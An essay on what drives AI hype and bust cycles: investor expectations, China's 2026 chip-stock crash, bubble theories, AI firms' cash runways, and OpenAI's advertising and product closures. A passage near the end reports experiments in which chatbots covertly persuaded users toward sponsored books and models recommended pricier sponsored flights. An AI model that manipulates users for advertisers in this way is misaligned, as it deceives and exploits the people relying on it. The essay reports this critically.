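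Enthusiasm for AI rose and collapsed twice when share prices had little to do with it. These episodes count against the narrow claim that stock market investors drive AI hype cycles. They fit better with the broader claim that the expectations of whoever funds AI drive them, because the officials and managers who funded it also paid in advance, based on promises.

### What came first after November 2022

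The current boom has a more obvious beginning. OpenAI released ChatGPT for free on 30 November 2022.

| Date | Use and technology | Investment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2019 | | Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI |
| June 2020 | OpenAI opens GPT-3 to selected developers | |
| August to October 2022 | Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, spreads | Two start-ups, Stability AI and Jasper, each raise over $100 million |
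| November 2022 | ChatGPT launches and gains a million users in five days | |
| January 2023 | ChatGPT reaches an estimated 100 million monthly users | Microsoft announces a further investment, reportedly $10 billion |
| May 2023 | | Nvidia forecasts sales far above expectations, and its shares rise 24% in a day |
| 2024 | | Capital spending at the four largest cloud and internet companies rises by about half, after a flat 2023 |

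Most of the investment came after the public had started using ChatGPT. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in generative AI at about $25 billion in 2023, roughly eight times the 2022 figure. Spending on data centres rose sharply even later. Nvidia's shares moved earlier, but still after ChatGPT's launch, rising about 80% between then and the May forecast.

The technical advance alone had not been enough. Developers could already pay to use closely related OpenAI models for months before ChatGPT appeared, and few people outside the industry noticed. ChatGPT added a simple chat window and was free. The journalist Brian Merchant told Hendrix (2025), in *What Are the Implications if the AI Boom Turns to Bust?*, that ChatGPT was a working demonstration that excited the general public, after years in which the industry had offered the metaverse, NFTs and cryptocurrency.

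Managers then began to fear the competition. Google reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks of ChatGPT's release and announced a rival chatbot in February 2023. It had already researched similar systems but had been slow to release them, so competition seems to have affected when Google released a chatbot more than its ability to build one.

Investors still contributed before the boom began. Microsoft's $1 billion in 2019 helped pay for the computers that trained OpenAI's models, and investors' money later covered the cost of answering millions of free questions. Without that money, OpenAI might have released ChatGPT later or charged for it from the first day, and far fewer people would have tried it. A small group of investors therefore helped to make the product, but the much larger group that invested after the public had shown an interest can't have started the boom.

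Investor expectations may have kept the AI boom going. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell by about a tenth in June 2023, according to the web analytics firm Similarweb, perhaps because students had gone on holiday. Investment continued anyway, and in September Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. If investors had been following monthly use alone, they should have become more cautious that summer.

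### China's shares fall while sales rise

In China, share prices diverged from sales much more clearly in 2026. The STAR 50, an index of technology companies listed in Shanghai, rose about 75% between April and June, according to *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026). By late October it had fallen 40% from its peak, and about $480 billion of market value had been lost. A 75% rise followed by a 40% fall leaves an index about 5% above its starting point, so the crash mostly undid one quarter's gains.

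The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026) reports that the fall in share prices had no obvious trigger. Traders mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from their data centres. Some companies would lose customers under such a ban. Shares in Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which make optical parts for American data centres, fell about 60%, partly because of that threat.

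Shares in Cambricon, which designs AI chips, fell while its business grew. They lost 37.1% between late June and 23 October, according to 郑 (2026), in *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*. Revenue from July to September was 3.53 billion yuan, up 104% from a year earlier, after growth of 76% in the previous quarter. Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue and profit were the highest since the company listed in 2020. MetaX, a rival whose shares had halved since July, expected its third-quarter revenue to be roughly four to five and a half times the year-earlier figure.

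Other companies reported slower revenue growth, of about 45% at Hygon, another chip designer, and about 8% at iFlytek, which sells speech and language software. The index's ratio of share prices to the past year's earnings fell from nearly 250 to around 100. If that happened over the same period as the 40% fall in prices, earnings rose by about half.

Chip sales are only an indirect measure of use, since a data centre can buy chips before it has customers for them. Cambricon's accounts also contain some warnings. 李 (2026), in *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%*, reports that its stock of chips and parts grew from about 4.9 billion yuan at the start of the year to 11.7 billion at the end of September, more than three times the quarter's revenue. The amount customers owed the company more than quadrupled in three months, and operations used slightly more cash than they brought in. The company may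 have been stocking up in case of shortages or export curbs, or it may have expected too many orders.

Expectations of future sales can therefore collapse while current sales are booming. Cambricon has set a target of at least 100 billion yuan of revenue from 2026 to 2028. If its revenue in the last quarter of 2026 matches the third quarter's, the total for that year will be about 13 billion, and it will need to average more than 43 billion a year in 2027 and 2028 to reach the target. A shareholder who had expected that much and now expects 30 billion a year has a good reason to sell, even after a record quarter.

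Government encouragement seems to have contributed to the rise. Chen Wensheng, a small business owner, told Reuters that he bought partly because state-backed funds had invested in companies such as the robot maker Unitree. Small investors applied for 8,000 times as many Unitree shares as were on offer to them, and the share price halved after trading began in August. Chen and his friends had taken official support for an industry as support for its share prices, but state-backed investors had been selling during the rally to restrain it.

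If investors' expectations also cause the use of AI, use and sales in China should weaken over the next year or two, most likely because companies will have less funding. Hong Hao, a fund manager quoted in The Straits Times, expects the fall to stop many companies from listing, which would leave them less to spend on chips and staff. Four months is too short to see that happen.

### Does enthusiasm follow a standard curve?

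Tests have found little support for Gartner's diagram, which suggests that technologies regularly go through a peak, a trough and a recovery. If they did, a fall like China's would be a normal stage. Michael Mullany, a venture investor, reviewed Gartner's yearly charts from 2000 to 2016. More than 200 technologies appeared on them, about 50 of them for a single year. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, moved along the curve roughly as drawn.

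Gartner's staff place technologies on the curve by judgement and often rename them, so Mullany was partly testing how Gartner makes its charts. *The Economist* tested the curve in 2024 by following breakthrough technologies over time. It estimated that perhaps a fifth went from innovation to excitement, then disappointment, then wide use. Many spread without a slump, and about six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered.

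Researchers who measure attention by counting newspaper articles find peaks and troughs of many shapes. Harro van Lente, Charlotte Spitters and Alexander Peine (2013) found quite different curves for internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductors. The hype cycle diagram therefore describes some technologies fairly well after the event, but it doesn't show whether AI is near a peak or whether a recovery would follow a crash.

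New markets regularly attract a rush of companies, most of which later leave, even without excited investors. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing* (Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2021) describes earlier studies that found this pattern for 46 products, from cars to penicillin, that reached the market before venture capital existed as an industry. The usual explanation is that companies try many designs because nobody knows at first what customers want, and when one design wins, the makers of the others close. So even if most of today's AI start-ups disappear, that alone won't show that their investors were foolish.

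#### What promises do

Sociologists of expectations study how forecasts about a technology change what people do. Their main finding is that a promise can help bring about what it describes. Van Lente traced a typical sequence in which a researcher promises that a technology will be able to do something, funders accept the promise and pay for the work, and the promise then becomes a requirement the researcher has to meet. Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years, worked partly this way. Chip companies and their suppliers planned around it, and each invested because it expected the others to keep to the schedule.

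By this account, asking whether investors or engineers drive the boom is too simple, because each group acts on what it expects of the other. The research also helps explain why investors can be more confident than the people doing the work. Donald MacKenzie's study of nuclear missile guidance found that the people who built the systems knew their weaknesses, while people one step away, who relied on the builders' reports, were the most certain.

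But promises don't always determine what happens. Annette Ruef and Jochen Markard (2010) studied fuel cells for heating and powering buildings, which newspapers praised around 2000 and then largely dropped. Many companies developing them continued after the excitement had passed. Nearly all this research consists of case studies, which can show how a promise attracted money in one instance but not how much difference promises make in general.

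### The same lamps in Cleveland and London

One historical case comes close to testing what investors add. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch compare how electric arc lighting arrived in two cities. In April 1879, Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with twelve lamps. The public was amazed, but nobody yet knew whether the profit would come from selling lamps or electricity. Wealthy local businesspeople bought shares in Brush's company and mostly kept them, since there was hardly anywhere to trade them. About forty dubious promoters also tried to raise money, but they seem to have raised little.

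A British company then brought the same system to London, where shares were much easier to trade. The London exchange listed small companies and settled trades once a fortnight, so people could buy shares they couldn't afford and sell them before they had to pay. In the first five months of 1882, electrical companies with £9 million of authorised capital registered in Britain. In May, shares in the main Brush company lost £600,000 in value in three days.

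The demonstrations came first in both London and Cleveland, but only London had a share boom. This suggests that the technology started the excitement and the market turned it into speculation. The comparison is useful because so much was the same in both cities, including the lamps, but they differed in other ways, and one pair of cities proves little. Goldfarb and Kirsch think the boom also did lasting harm. After the crash, gas companies lobbied against the new industry, Parliament restricted it, and London went without electric light into the 1890s while Paris and New York had it.

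### When a fall in prices is nobody's mistake

Even where investors do enlarge a boom, they may be paying a sensible price. If a company's growth is uncertain, its shares are worth more than they would be if investors knew it would grow at the average rate. A firm that will make $1 billion next year, with profits discounted at 10%, is worth $20 billion if its profits grow steadily at 5% a year. If growth is equally likely to be 3% or 7%, the firm will be worth either $14.3 billion or $33.3 billion, and the average is $23.8 billion. If growth then turns out to be 3%, the shares lose 40%, even though every buyer judged the odds correctly. Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi used this reasoning in 2006 to argue that internet shares in the late 1990s might not have been overpriced.

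Their *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009) explains how prices can fall even when the technology succeeds:

1. At first, a few companies try the technology. Its failure would hurt only them, so investors can protect themselves by owning many different shares, and they accept an ordinary return.
2. The early results are good. Investors expect higher profits, and prices rise.
3. The whole economy starts to adopt the technology. A setback would now damage wages, profits and most other shares at the same time, so owning many shares no longer gives protection.
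4. Investors want a higher return for bearing that risk. They discount future profits more heavily, and prices fall.

Suppose good results raise the firm's expected growth from 4% to 6% while investors still want a 10% return. Its value rises from $16.7 billion to $25 billion. If wide adoption then leads investors to want 11.5%, the value falls 27% to $18.2 billion, even though expected growth is still 6%. Pástor and Veronesi found that American railway shares before 1861 and internet shares in the 1990s did become more volatile, and moved more closely with the rest of the market, as the technologies spread.

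They add that people see this pattern only afterwards, because they look back at technologies that succeeded. An investor at the time could not have known a fall was coming. Janeway and colleagues point out that this does not rule out investors also being carried away.

The theory helps explain China's sudden fall. At its June peak, the STAR 50 traded at more than 80 times the next year's expected earnings. In the growth formula, a ratio of 80 means that the discount rate exceeds the growth rate by only 1.25 percentage points. If that gap widens to about 2.1 points, the price falls by 40%. The fall could therefore have happened without a visible trigger, through a change of less than one point in the growth investors expect or the return they require. This does not show that 80 was a reasonable ratio.

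### Buying in order to resell

Michael Harrison and David Kreps (1978) described investors who knowingly pay more than they think a share's profits are worth. For example, two investors, Ana and Ben, might be valuing a share that will make one payment in two years, with interest rates at zero. Next year, with equal odds, the company's AI model will either do well on technical tests but sell slowly, or do badly on the tests but sell well. Ana trusts tests and Ben trusts sales, so they will value the share differently.

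| | Good tests, slow sales | Poor tests, good sales | Own estimate today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | $100 | $60 | $80 |
| Ben | $60 | $100 | $80 |
| Price next year | $100 | $100 | |

Today, both expect the payment to average $80. But whether the test results are good or bad, one of them will then be willing to pay $100. Ana can plan to keep the share if the results are good and sell it to Ben if they aren't, and Ben can plan the reverse. Each will therefore pay up to $100 now, $20 more than they expect the share to pay out, even though neither is an optimist overall. The extra $20 is the value of being able to sell to whoever is more hopeful next year.

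If the truth lies halfway between their views, the share will pay $80 whatever happens. The person who buys it today can resell it for the $100 they paid, so they judged the market correctly. The person holding it at the end loses $20 because they were wrong about the company.

The effect occurs only if investors can resell and doubters find it hard to bet against the share by borrowing and selling it. If doubters could do that freely, they would push the price back towards $80. Nobody can easily bet against shares in a private start-up, so the most enthusiastic fund sets the price. The valuation of a private AI laboratory is therefore weaker evidence of what investors as a whole believe than the share price of a large listed company.

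José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong (2003) attribute the disagreement to overconfidence, with each investor putting too much weight on one kind of news. Their model predicts that overpriced shares will also trade unusually often. China offered a good test in the 1990s, when some companies issued two classes of share with identical rights, one for Chinese investors and one for foreigners. Jianping Mei, Scheinkman and Xiong (2009) found that the Chinese class cost several times as much on average and traded far more, and that the companies whose Chinese shares traded most tended to have the largest price gaps.

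AI shares were also heavily traded in 2026. AI companies made up 42% of the value of Chinese shares but 57% of the trading, according to Goldman Sachs figures in The Straits Times. For each yuan of value, AI shares changed hands about 1.8 times as often as other shares. This fits the resale theory but doesn't prove it, because real news about a fast-changing industry also causes trading.

Some professionals seem to buy in this way. Markus Brunnermeier and Stefan Nagel (2004) found that hedge funds held a lot of technology stock during the dot-com boom and tended to sell each stock before its price fell. The end of that boom also fits this explanation. Founders and early funds usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell, and many of these waiting periods ended in early 2000. Venture funds distributed more than $20 billion in shares and cash to their backers in the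 first quarter, up from less than $4 billion two quarters earlier. The Nasdaq peaked that March. When many more shares come up for sale, the few most optimistic buyers can no longer buy them all, so the price has to fall far enough to attract people with lower estimates. There will be a similar test when Anthropic's employees can sell the rest of their shares.

### What plentiful money pays for

Investors might overpay and still do some good, depending on what the money funds. When venture capital is plentiful, funds might back worse start-ups or merely riskier ones. Either would lead to more failures, but only the riskier start-ups should also produce bigger successes.

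Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, used this difference to study 12,285 US start-ups that first raised venture capital between 1985 and 2004. They measured how hot the market was by counting the other start-ups funded in the same quarter, then compared a quarter busier than 75% of the others with one busier than only 25%. Start-ups first funded in the busier quarter had about a 35% chance of bankruptcy, compared with 20% for those in the quieter one. But among start-ups that later went public, those from the busier quarter were worth $54 million more on the day they listed, roughly a sixth of the average value. They also held more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often.

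The pattern remained when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each venture fund with itself at different times, so the rush of inexperienced funds was not its only cause. The larger successes came mainly from experienced funds, while less experienced funds had the extra failures but few of the larger successes.

A hot market might simply coincide with exciting inventions, which are risky and attract money at any time. To test this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the sums raised one to two years earlier by buyout funds, which purchase established companies. Buyout and start-up funding tend to rise together because pension funds and universities often decide how much to put into private companies in general, but the earlier buyout sums should be unrelated to how promising new inventions are. Increases in venture funding associated with those sums still led to riskier start-ups, and the effect was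 larger than in the simple comparison.

This is some of the best evidence that investors' money changes what gets built, whatever the state of the technology. It isn't conclusive, because general optimism could both raise money for buyouts and make founders bolder two years later. The figures for listed companies also cover only successful startups, so they don't show whether the larger successes paid for the extra failures. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf suspect the successes did so only for experienced funds.

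A later model, which they set out in *Financing Risk and Innovation* (2017), explains why new ideas may need hot markets. Suppose a first experiment costs $5 million and has a one-in-five chance of working. If it works, another $20 million will turn it into a company worth $60 million. An investor who is sure that somebody will provide the second sum expects a gain of $3 million:

0.2 × (60 − 20) − 5 = 3

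If there is only an even chance that anyone will provide it, the expected result is a loss of $1 million:

0.2 × 0.5 × (60 − 20) − 5 = −1

If investors fear that later funding will dry up, nobody will fund the start-up, even though its idea is no worse. Giving the founders all $25 million at the start would remove that risk, but if they spent it whatever the experiment showed, the investor would expect to lose $13 million. A safer start-up, with a four-in-five chance of success, could take the whole sum at once and still be worth backing. Fear that funding will dry up therefore does most harm to the most unusual projects, and investors who expect others to keep funding a project can make each other's bets sensible. This dependence also makes a boom fragile, because a project can quickly stop being worth funding if the mood changes.

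### Four signs of a bubble

All these theories allow for a boom and a bust. Goldfarb and Kirsch call a boom and bust a bubble only if investors were fooled, rather than making a reasonable bet that failed. It is hard to tell which happened, even a century later. In 1879, shares in Alexander Graham Bell's telephone company rose from $50 to $600 within months. But during those months Western Union, its most dangerous competitor, agreed to stay out of the telephone business, so buyers may only have been responding to very good news.

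To find out when bubbles occur, Goldfarb and Kirsch studied 58 major inventions from 1850 to 1970, including many that never had one. Four signs made a bubble more likely:

- *Uncertainty* about who will profit from the invention and how. Radio was plainly useful in the early 1920s, but people didn't know whether the money lay in broadcasts, radio sets or department stores' advertising.
- *Pure plays*, meaning companies whose fortunes depend almost entirely on the invention and whose shares people can buy.
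- *A shared story* about the future that brings investors together, often after a striking event. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 airline and aircraft companies listed their shares.
- *Novice investors*. By 2000, newcomers to venture capital were making 40% of its investments, up from 10% in the early 1990s.

In October 2025, Merchant reported in *Wired* that Goldfarb gave AI 8 out of a possible 8 on this framework. The score is a judgement, not a measurement, but it helps that Goldfarb and Kirsch fixed their method before trying it on 30 more recent technologies, and before ChatGPT existed. Merchant told Hendrix that uncertainty and the shared story were "off the charts", but that pure plays and novices were perhaps not on the same scale, a difference that a maximum score can't show.

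Two of the signs are also partly circular, because Goldfarb and Kirsch label a boom and bust a bubble if many novices took part and a recognisable story went with it. They acknowledge that none of the signs is necessary or sufficient, and they devote part of a chapter to inventions that should have had a bubble under their theory but did not.

The signs have moved in different directions since Goldfarb gave his score. He had said that a few years into a new technology people usually have some idea of how it will make money, but that this was still unclear for AI. It is clearer now, because businesses pay a great deal for coding agents. The journalist Derek Thompson argues that companies usually build too fast and revenue comes too slowly, but that AI in 2026 looks like a rare exception because revenue has surged alongside spending. But pure plays have also become easier to buy since Anthropic's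 listing. In *Updating our AI bubble call*, the economist Jared Bernstein, writing as econjared, thought in the summer of 2026 that spending and valuations had moved further ahead of profits since he first warned of a bubble.

Thompson and Bernstein can both be right, because revenue can grow at a record pace and still fall short of what would justify a share price. A high score also doesn't predict when prices will fall or show whether the technology is useful. Radio stocks had a bubble, yet by 1940 about four-fifths of American homes had a radio. A share in RCA, the leading radio company, cost $568 at its peak in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Anyone who bought at the peak had to wait until the 1960s to get their money back, and by then RCA earned most of its money from television.

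## How does the demand for cash change what AI companies sell?

Many radio companies did not survive the crash in radio shares, though radio itself did. A company with a useful product still has to pay its bills until customers' payments cover them. How long it can do that depends on its investors' patience, which depends on the company's cash, debts and contracts, and on who controls the votes.

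### What sets investor patience

A company's runway is the time its cash would last if nobody gave it any more:

runway = cash in hand ÷ cash used per year

OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). 新浪财经's *OpenAI烧钱远超预期，1.25万亿估值的上市计划会推迟吗？* (2026), an AI-written article, says OpenAI held more than $100 billion at the end of September and puts its 2027 cash use at $40 billion. At the 2027 rate, that cash would last about two and a half years.

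Such forecasts can be badly wrong. At the start of 2026, OpenAI expected to use only $25 billion in cash that year. It expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027. If revenue reached only $70 billion and the company could not cut its costs, it would use $75 billion in cash that year, and $100 billion would last 16 months.

Anthropic brought in more cash than it used in the first half of 2026, so at that rate it would not run out of cash. But Tully reports that the company has started to buy the chips for some data centres that other companies run. Chips and similar equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost, so Anthropic's capital spending will probably rise sharply.

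Higher interest rates make investors less patient, because they can earn more elsewhere. In the growth formula, raising the required return from 10% to 11% takes 9% off the value of a firm that isn't growing and 33% off one growing at 8% a year. Companies whose profits are furthest in the future therefore lose the most value.

Repayment dates matter because a lender, unlike a shareholder, can demand money on a fixed day. Offers of funding can also expire. AllMind quotes an Amazon filing about a funding facility for Anthropic that has $15 billion left and ends 30 months after a "liquidity event". If Anthropic's listing counts as one, the facility ends in May 2029.

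Voting control can protect managers from impatient shareholders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the company's founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects most of the directors. Other shareholders can't vote the managers out, but they can sell their shares, which can lower the share price. New shares then raise less money, and employees' shares are worth less.

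Investors judge a listed company every trading day, and a private one when it tries to raise money. In September 2026, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It later cut this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reports that it had raised about $11 billion by early December.

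新浪财经 attributes investors' caution to OpenAI's fast-rising spending and to its comparison with Anthropic, which was generating cash. But Anthropic had also just raised $117.6 billion, partly from the same kinds of investors, so they may have been cautious because they had less money left to invest rather than because they were losing patience.

### How a fixed contract shortens the runway

Suppose an AI company has $60 billion in cash and $40 billion in annual revenue, which grows by 25% a year. Renting computers as needed takes 80% of revenue, and other costs are $20 billion a year. The company uses $12 billion of its cash in the first year, then less each year as revenue grows. It starts to generate cash in the sixth year, with about $26 billion still in the bank, although at the first year's rate the cash would have lasted only five years.

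Now suppose the company had expected revenue to grow by 50% a year and had signed contracts for all the computers it would then need. Revenue still grows by 25%. The table shows both cases in billions of dollars.

| Year | Revenue | Computing, rented as needed | Cash left | Computing, under contract | Cash left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 32 | 48 | 32 | 48 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 38 | 48 | 30 |
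| 3 | 62.5 | 50 | 30.5 | 72 | 0.5 |

With the contracts, the company has almost no cash left at the end of the third year, even though its revenue is 56% higher than in the first, and it runs out within the first week of the fourth. If it also had to repay a $20 billion loan at the end of the second year, it would run out about four months into the third. But the contracts were not reckless, because if revenue had grown by 50% a year as expected, the company's cash would never have fallen below $38 billion.

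A company in this position can also try to get commitments from its customers. Anthropic has been offering businesses lower rates if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend they can't cancel, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). By June 2026, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver and at least $475 billion of planned purchases from cloud companies, so its customers had committed about two cents for every dollar Anthropic had committed to spend.

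### What should happen when investors want margins

In Aghion and Stein's model, managers switch their focus from growth to margins when investors reward margins. An AI company whose investors want cash should therefore raise its prices, spend less on serving each user, and close products that attract attention but earn little.

Knowing when investors became less patient helps test this. For OpenAI, the clearest sign is the reduced funding round of autumn 2026. But in March it had just secured $120 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *As Costs Mount, OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win*, so a shortage of willing investors can't explain what it did before then. Its managers may still have been improving the accounts before a share listing they were considering for 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026) reported that in June the company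 was weighing a delay because technology shares were volatile.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, an $8-a-month subscription, according to MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format*. The test began in the United States on 9 February. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says that advertisements help pay for the expensive infrastructure that the free and cheap versions need. Free users can turn off the advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages.

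OpenAI set limits on advertising in the same announcement. Advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers and appear separately with a label. Advertisers can't see conversations. OpenAI doesn't show advertisements to people it believes are under 18, or next to conversations about subjects such as health and politics.

An advertisement's place in ChatGPT depends on both the advertiser's bid and the advertisement's relevance. A language model works out what the user wants from several messages and then runs an auction, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the auction as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In a typical auction of this kind, a hotel that bids $3 with a relevance score of 0.5 gets 1.5 points, and a campsite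 that bids $2 with a score of 0.9 gets 1.8. The campsite wins and pays just enough to match the hotel's points, about $1.67. Knowing more about what users want can help OpenAI show more useful advertisements and charge more for them.

The run rate of OpenAI's advertising business grew from $100 million in March, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, to $1 billion by the end of August, when advertisements were available in more than 40 countries (OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026)). It reached $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

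These figures look less impressive beside OpenAI's own target. In April, it expected $2.5 billion of advertising revenue in 2026, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Notches $1 Billion Ad Milestone*. Even on the generous assumption that it earned at the August rate from the first day of the test through August, at the pre-holiday rate from September to November, and at the Cyber Monday rate throughout December, the total would be only about $1.3 billion.

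Even $3 billion a year in advertising revenue would cover less than 7% of the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2026. That revenue would come to about $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, whereas Meta's revenue in 2024 was roughly $50 for each daily user of its apps. OpenAI therefore has a strong incentive to show more advertisements.

The cost of serving free users explains the decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT better than impatient investors do. Only about one in eighteen ChatGPT users was paying in early 2026. Google had plenty of cash, yet it extended advertisements in its AI search summaries to desktop computers in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). Patient investors had allowed OpenAI to run ChatGPT without advertisements for three years. If OpenAI had had only its customers' money, it would probably have needed advertisements or a smaller free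 service much sooner.

### Limits, price rises and price cuts

Companies have mostly blamed usage limits on a lack of computing power, and the evidence supports them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI limited free users of its video generator Sora to six videos a day. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, wrote, "Our GPUs are melting", referring to the chips that run the models. TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* reports that Google restricted its image generator at the same time. Google faced the same shortage even though its finances were very different from OpenAI's.

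Anthropic's reasons were more mixed. In July 2025 it announced weekly limits for subscribers, starting on 28 August. It said some people were running its coding agent around the clock or sharing accounts, and that the limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. One customer on a $200 monthly plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Whoever owns it, a company that sells unlimited use at a flat price has a reason to prevent such heavy use.

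In June 2025, Cursor, a code editor that relies largely on other companies' models, replaced a fixed number of monthly requests with a $20 allowance of metered use. Its maker, Anysphere, said newer models could take on longer tasks, which cost far more to run. After customers complained about unexpected charges, the company apologised and offered refunds. Anysphere had raised $900 million that month, so the cost of the models explains the change better than a shortage of investors' money does.

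Microsoft had even less need for cash when it raised prices. In January 2025 it added its AI assistant to its consumer office software and increased the US price of a personal subscription from $6.99 to $9.99 a month. It said the increase was its first in twelve years and reflected the features it had added. Australia's consumer regulator sued Microsoft that October, alleging that it had hidden a cheaper, assistant-free plan from about 2.7 million customers. Microsoft apologised and offered refunds. The case fits rysiek's account of captive customers well, and it shows that a rich company may also use an AI feature to raise prices.

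In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI used "aggressive price cuts" to win business, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). This is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, while the adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Adjusted costs therefore grew by $4.1 billion, or about $1.24 for every extra dollar of revenue.

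Those results could please investors whether they look at margins or growth. The loss fell from 150% of revenue to 109%, even though it grew in dollars. Competition is the most likely reason for the cuts, since Anthropic's revenue had passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter. A company that needs cash can't simply raise prices if its customers can go elsewhere.

### Sora and the turn to business customers

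Sora's closure fits the theory better, though less well than it first appears. OpenAI launched the video app in September 2025, and it soon topped the iPhone's download chart. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 24 March 2026 it would close the app, website and developer service. In CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*, the company said it had to make trade-offs on products with high computing costs.

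*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora was losing roughly $1 million a day and that its daily users had fallen from about a million to less than half that. The loss was more than $2 a day for each daily user, or over $60 a month, three times the price of the subscription that gave limited access to the newest version.

Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) connects Sora's closure to a possible share listing. But closing Sora saved relatively little money. Its loss of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, less than 1% of the cash OpenAI expects to use in 2026. The closure also freed chips, which OpenAI reportedly moved to a new model for coding and business products. Tangermann, in *The Real Reason OpenAI Shut Sora Down*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI closed Sora to free those chips.

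A shortage of computing power therefore best explains the closure, while competition explains how OpenAI reassigned the chips. Anthropic was earning far more from coding tools than OpenAI could expect from short videos. Investors may have reinforced OpenAI's choice, but a company owned entirely by its staff would have had the same reason to make it.

The same month, OpenAI's executives decided to pull back from what they called "side quests" and concentrate on businesses and programmers. According to Sacra, business customers supplied more than half of OpenAI's revenue by mid-August, and the run rate from those customers had grown by 50% since the start of July, compared with 35% for the company as a whole. Businesses can pay far more than most consumers if a tool saves their staff time, but Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reported in June that some businesses were already looking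 for cheaper models.

### When the need for cash helps customers and when it harms them

The need to earn money can improve what a company sells. Sora attracted a lot of attention, but too few people kept using it or paid enough to cover its costs. OpenAI moved Sora's chips to coding tools, whose customers were paying for each use. That doesn't prove Sora was a hype product, since OpenAI may have expected people to keep using it. But with plentiful funding, OpenAI could more easily have kept the app open for its download figures.

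The harm depends on how a company gets paid:

| Payment | What an extra hour of use does | Possible harm to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat subscription | Adds cost | Tighter limits or a cheaper model |
| Fee for each use | Adds revenue | More text than the task needs |
| Advertising | Adds revenue from advertisers | Longer conversations and biased recommendations |

Chatbots can steer purchases very effectively. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. With ordinary search placement, people chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot tried to persuade them, they chose one 61.2% of the time. A "Sponsored" label did not significantly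 reduce the effect, and when the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, fewer than 10% of people noticed.

OpenAI says its advertisements don't affect ChatGPT's answers, so the experiment tested something the company has promised not to do. But in September 2026 OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an advertisement (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). Users know that a business pays for the agent, but Salvi and colleagues' result for labels suggests that knowing this may not protect them much.

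Users have some defences. *Just Ask for a Table* describes an earlier test of 23 models in which, after a gentle instruction from the operator, most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. It reports that one short request from the user stopped such recommendations in twelve models. Few people will think to make that request unless they suspect that someone is steering them.

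*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warns that a company might train a model to earn advertising revenue at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's rules forbid this, but outsiders can't inspect the training.

#### What happened at earlier internet companies

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, wrote in 1998 that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". By 2000, Google was selling advertisements. Battelle (2026), in *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*, thinks OpenAI hopes to repeat Google's success, although the two stories differ.

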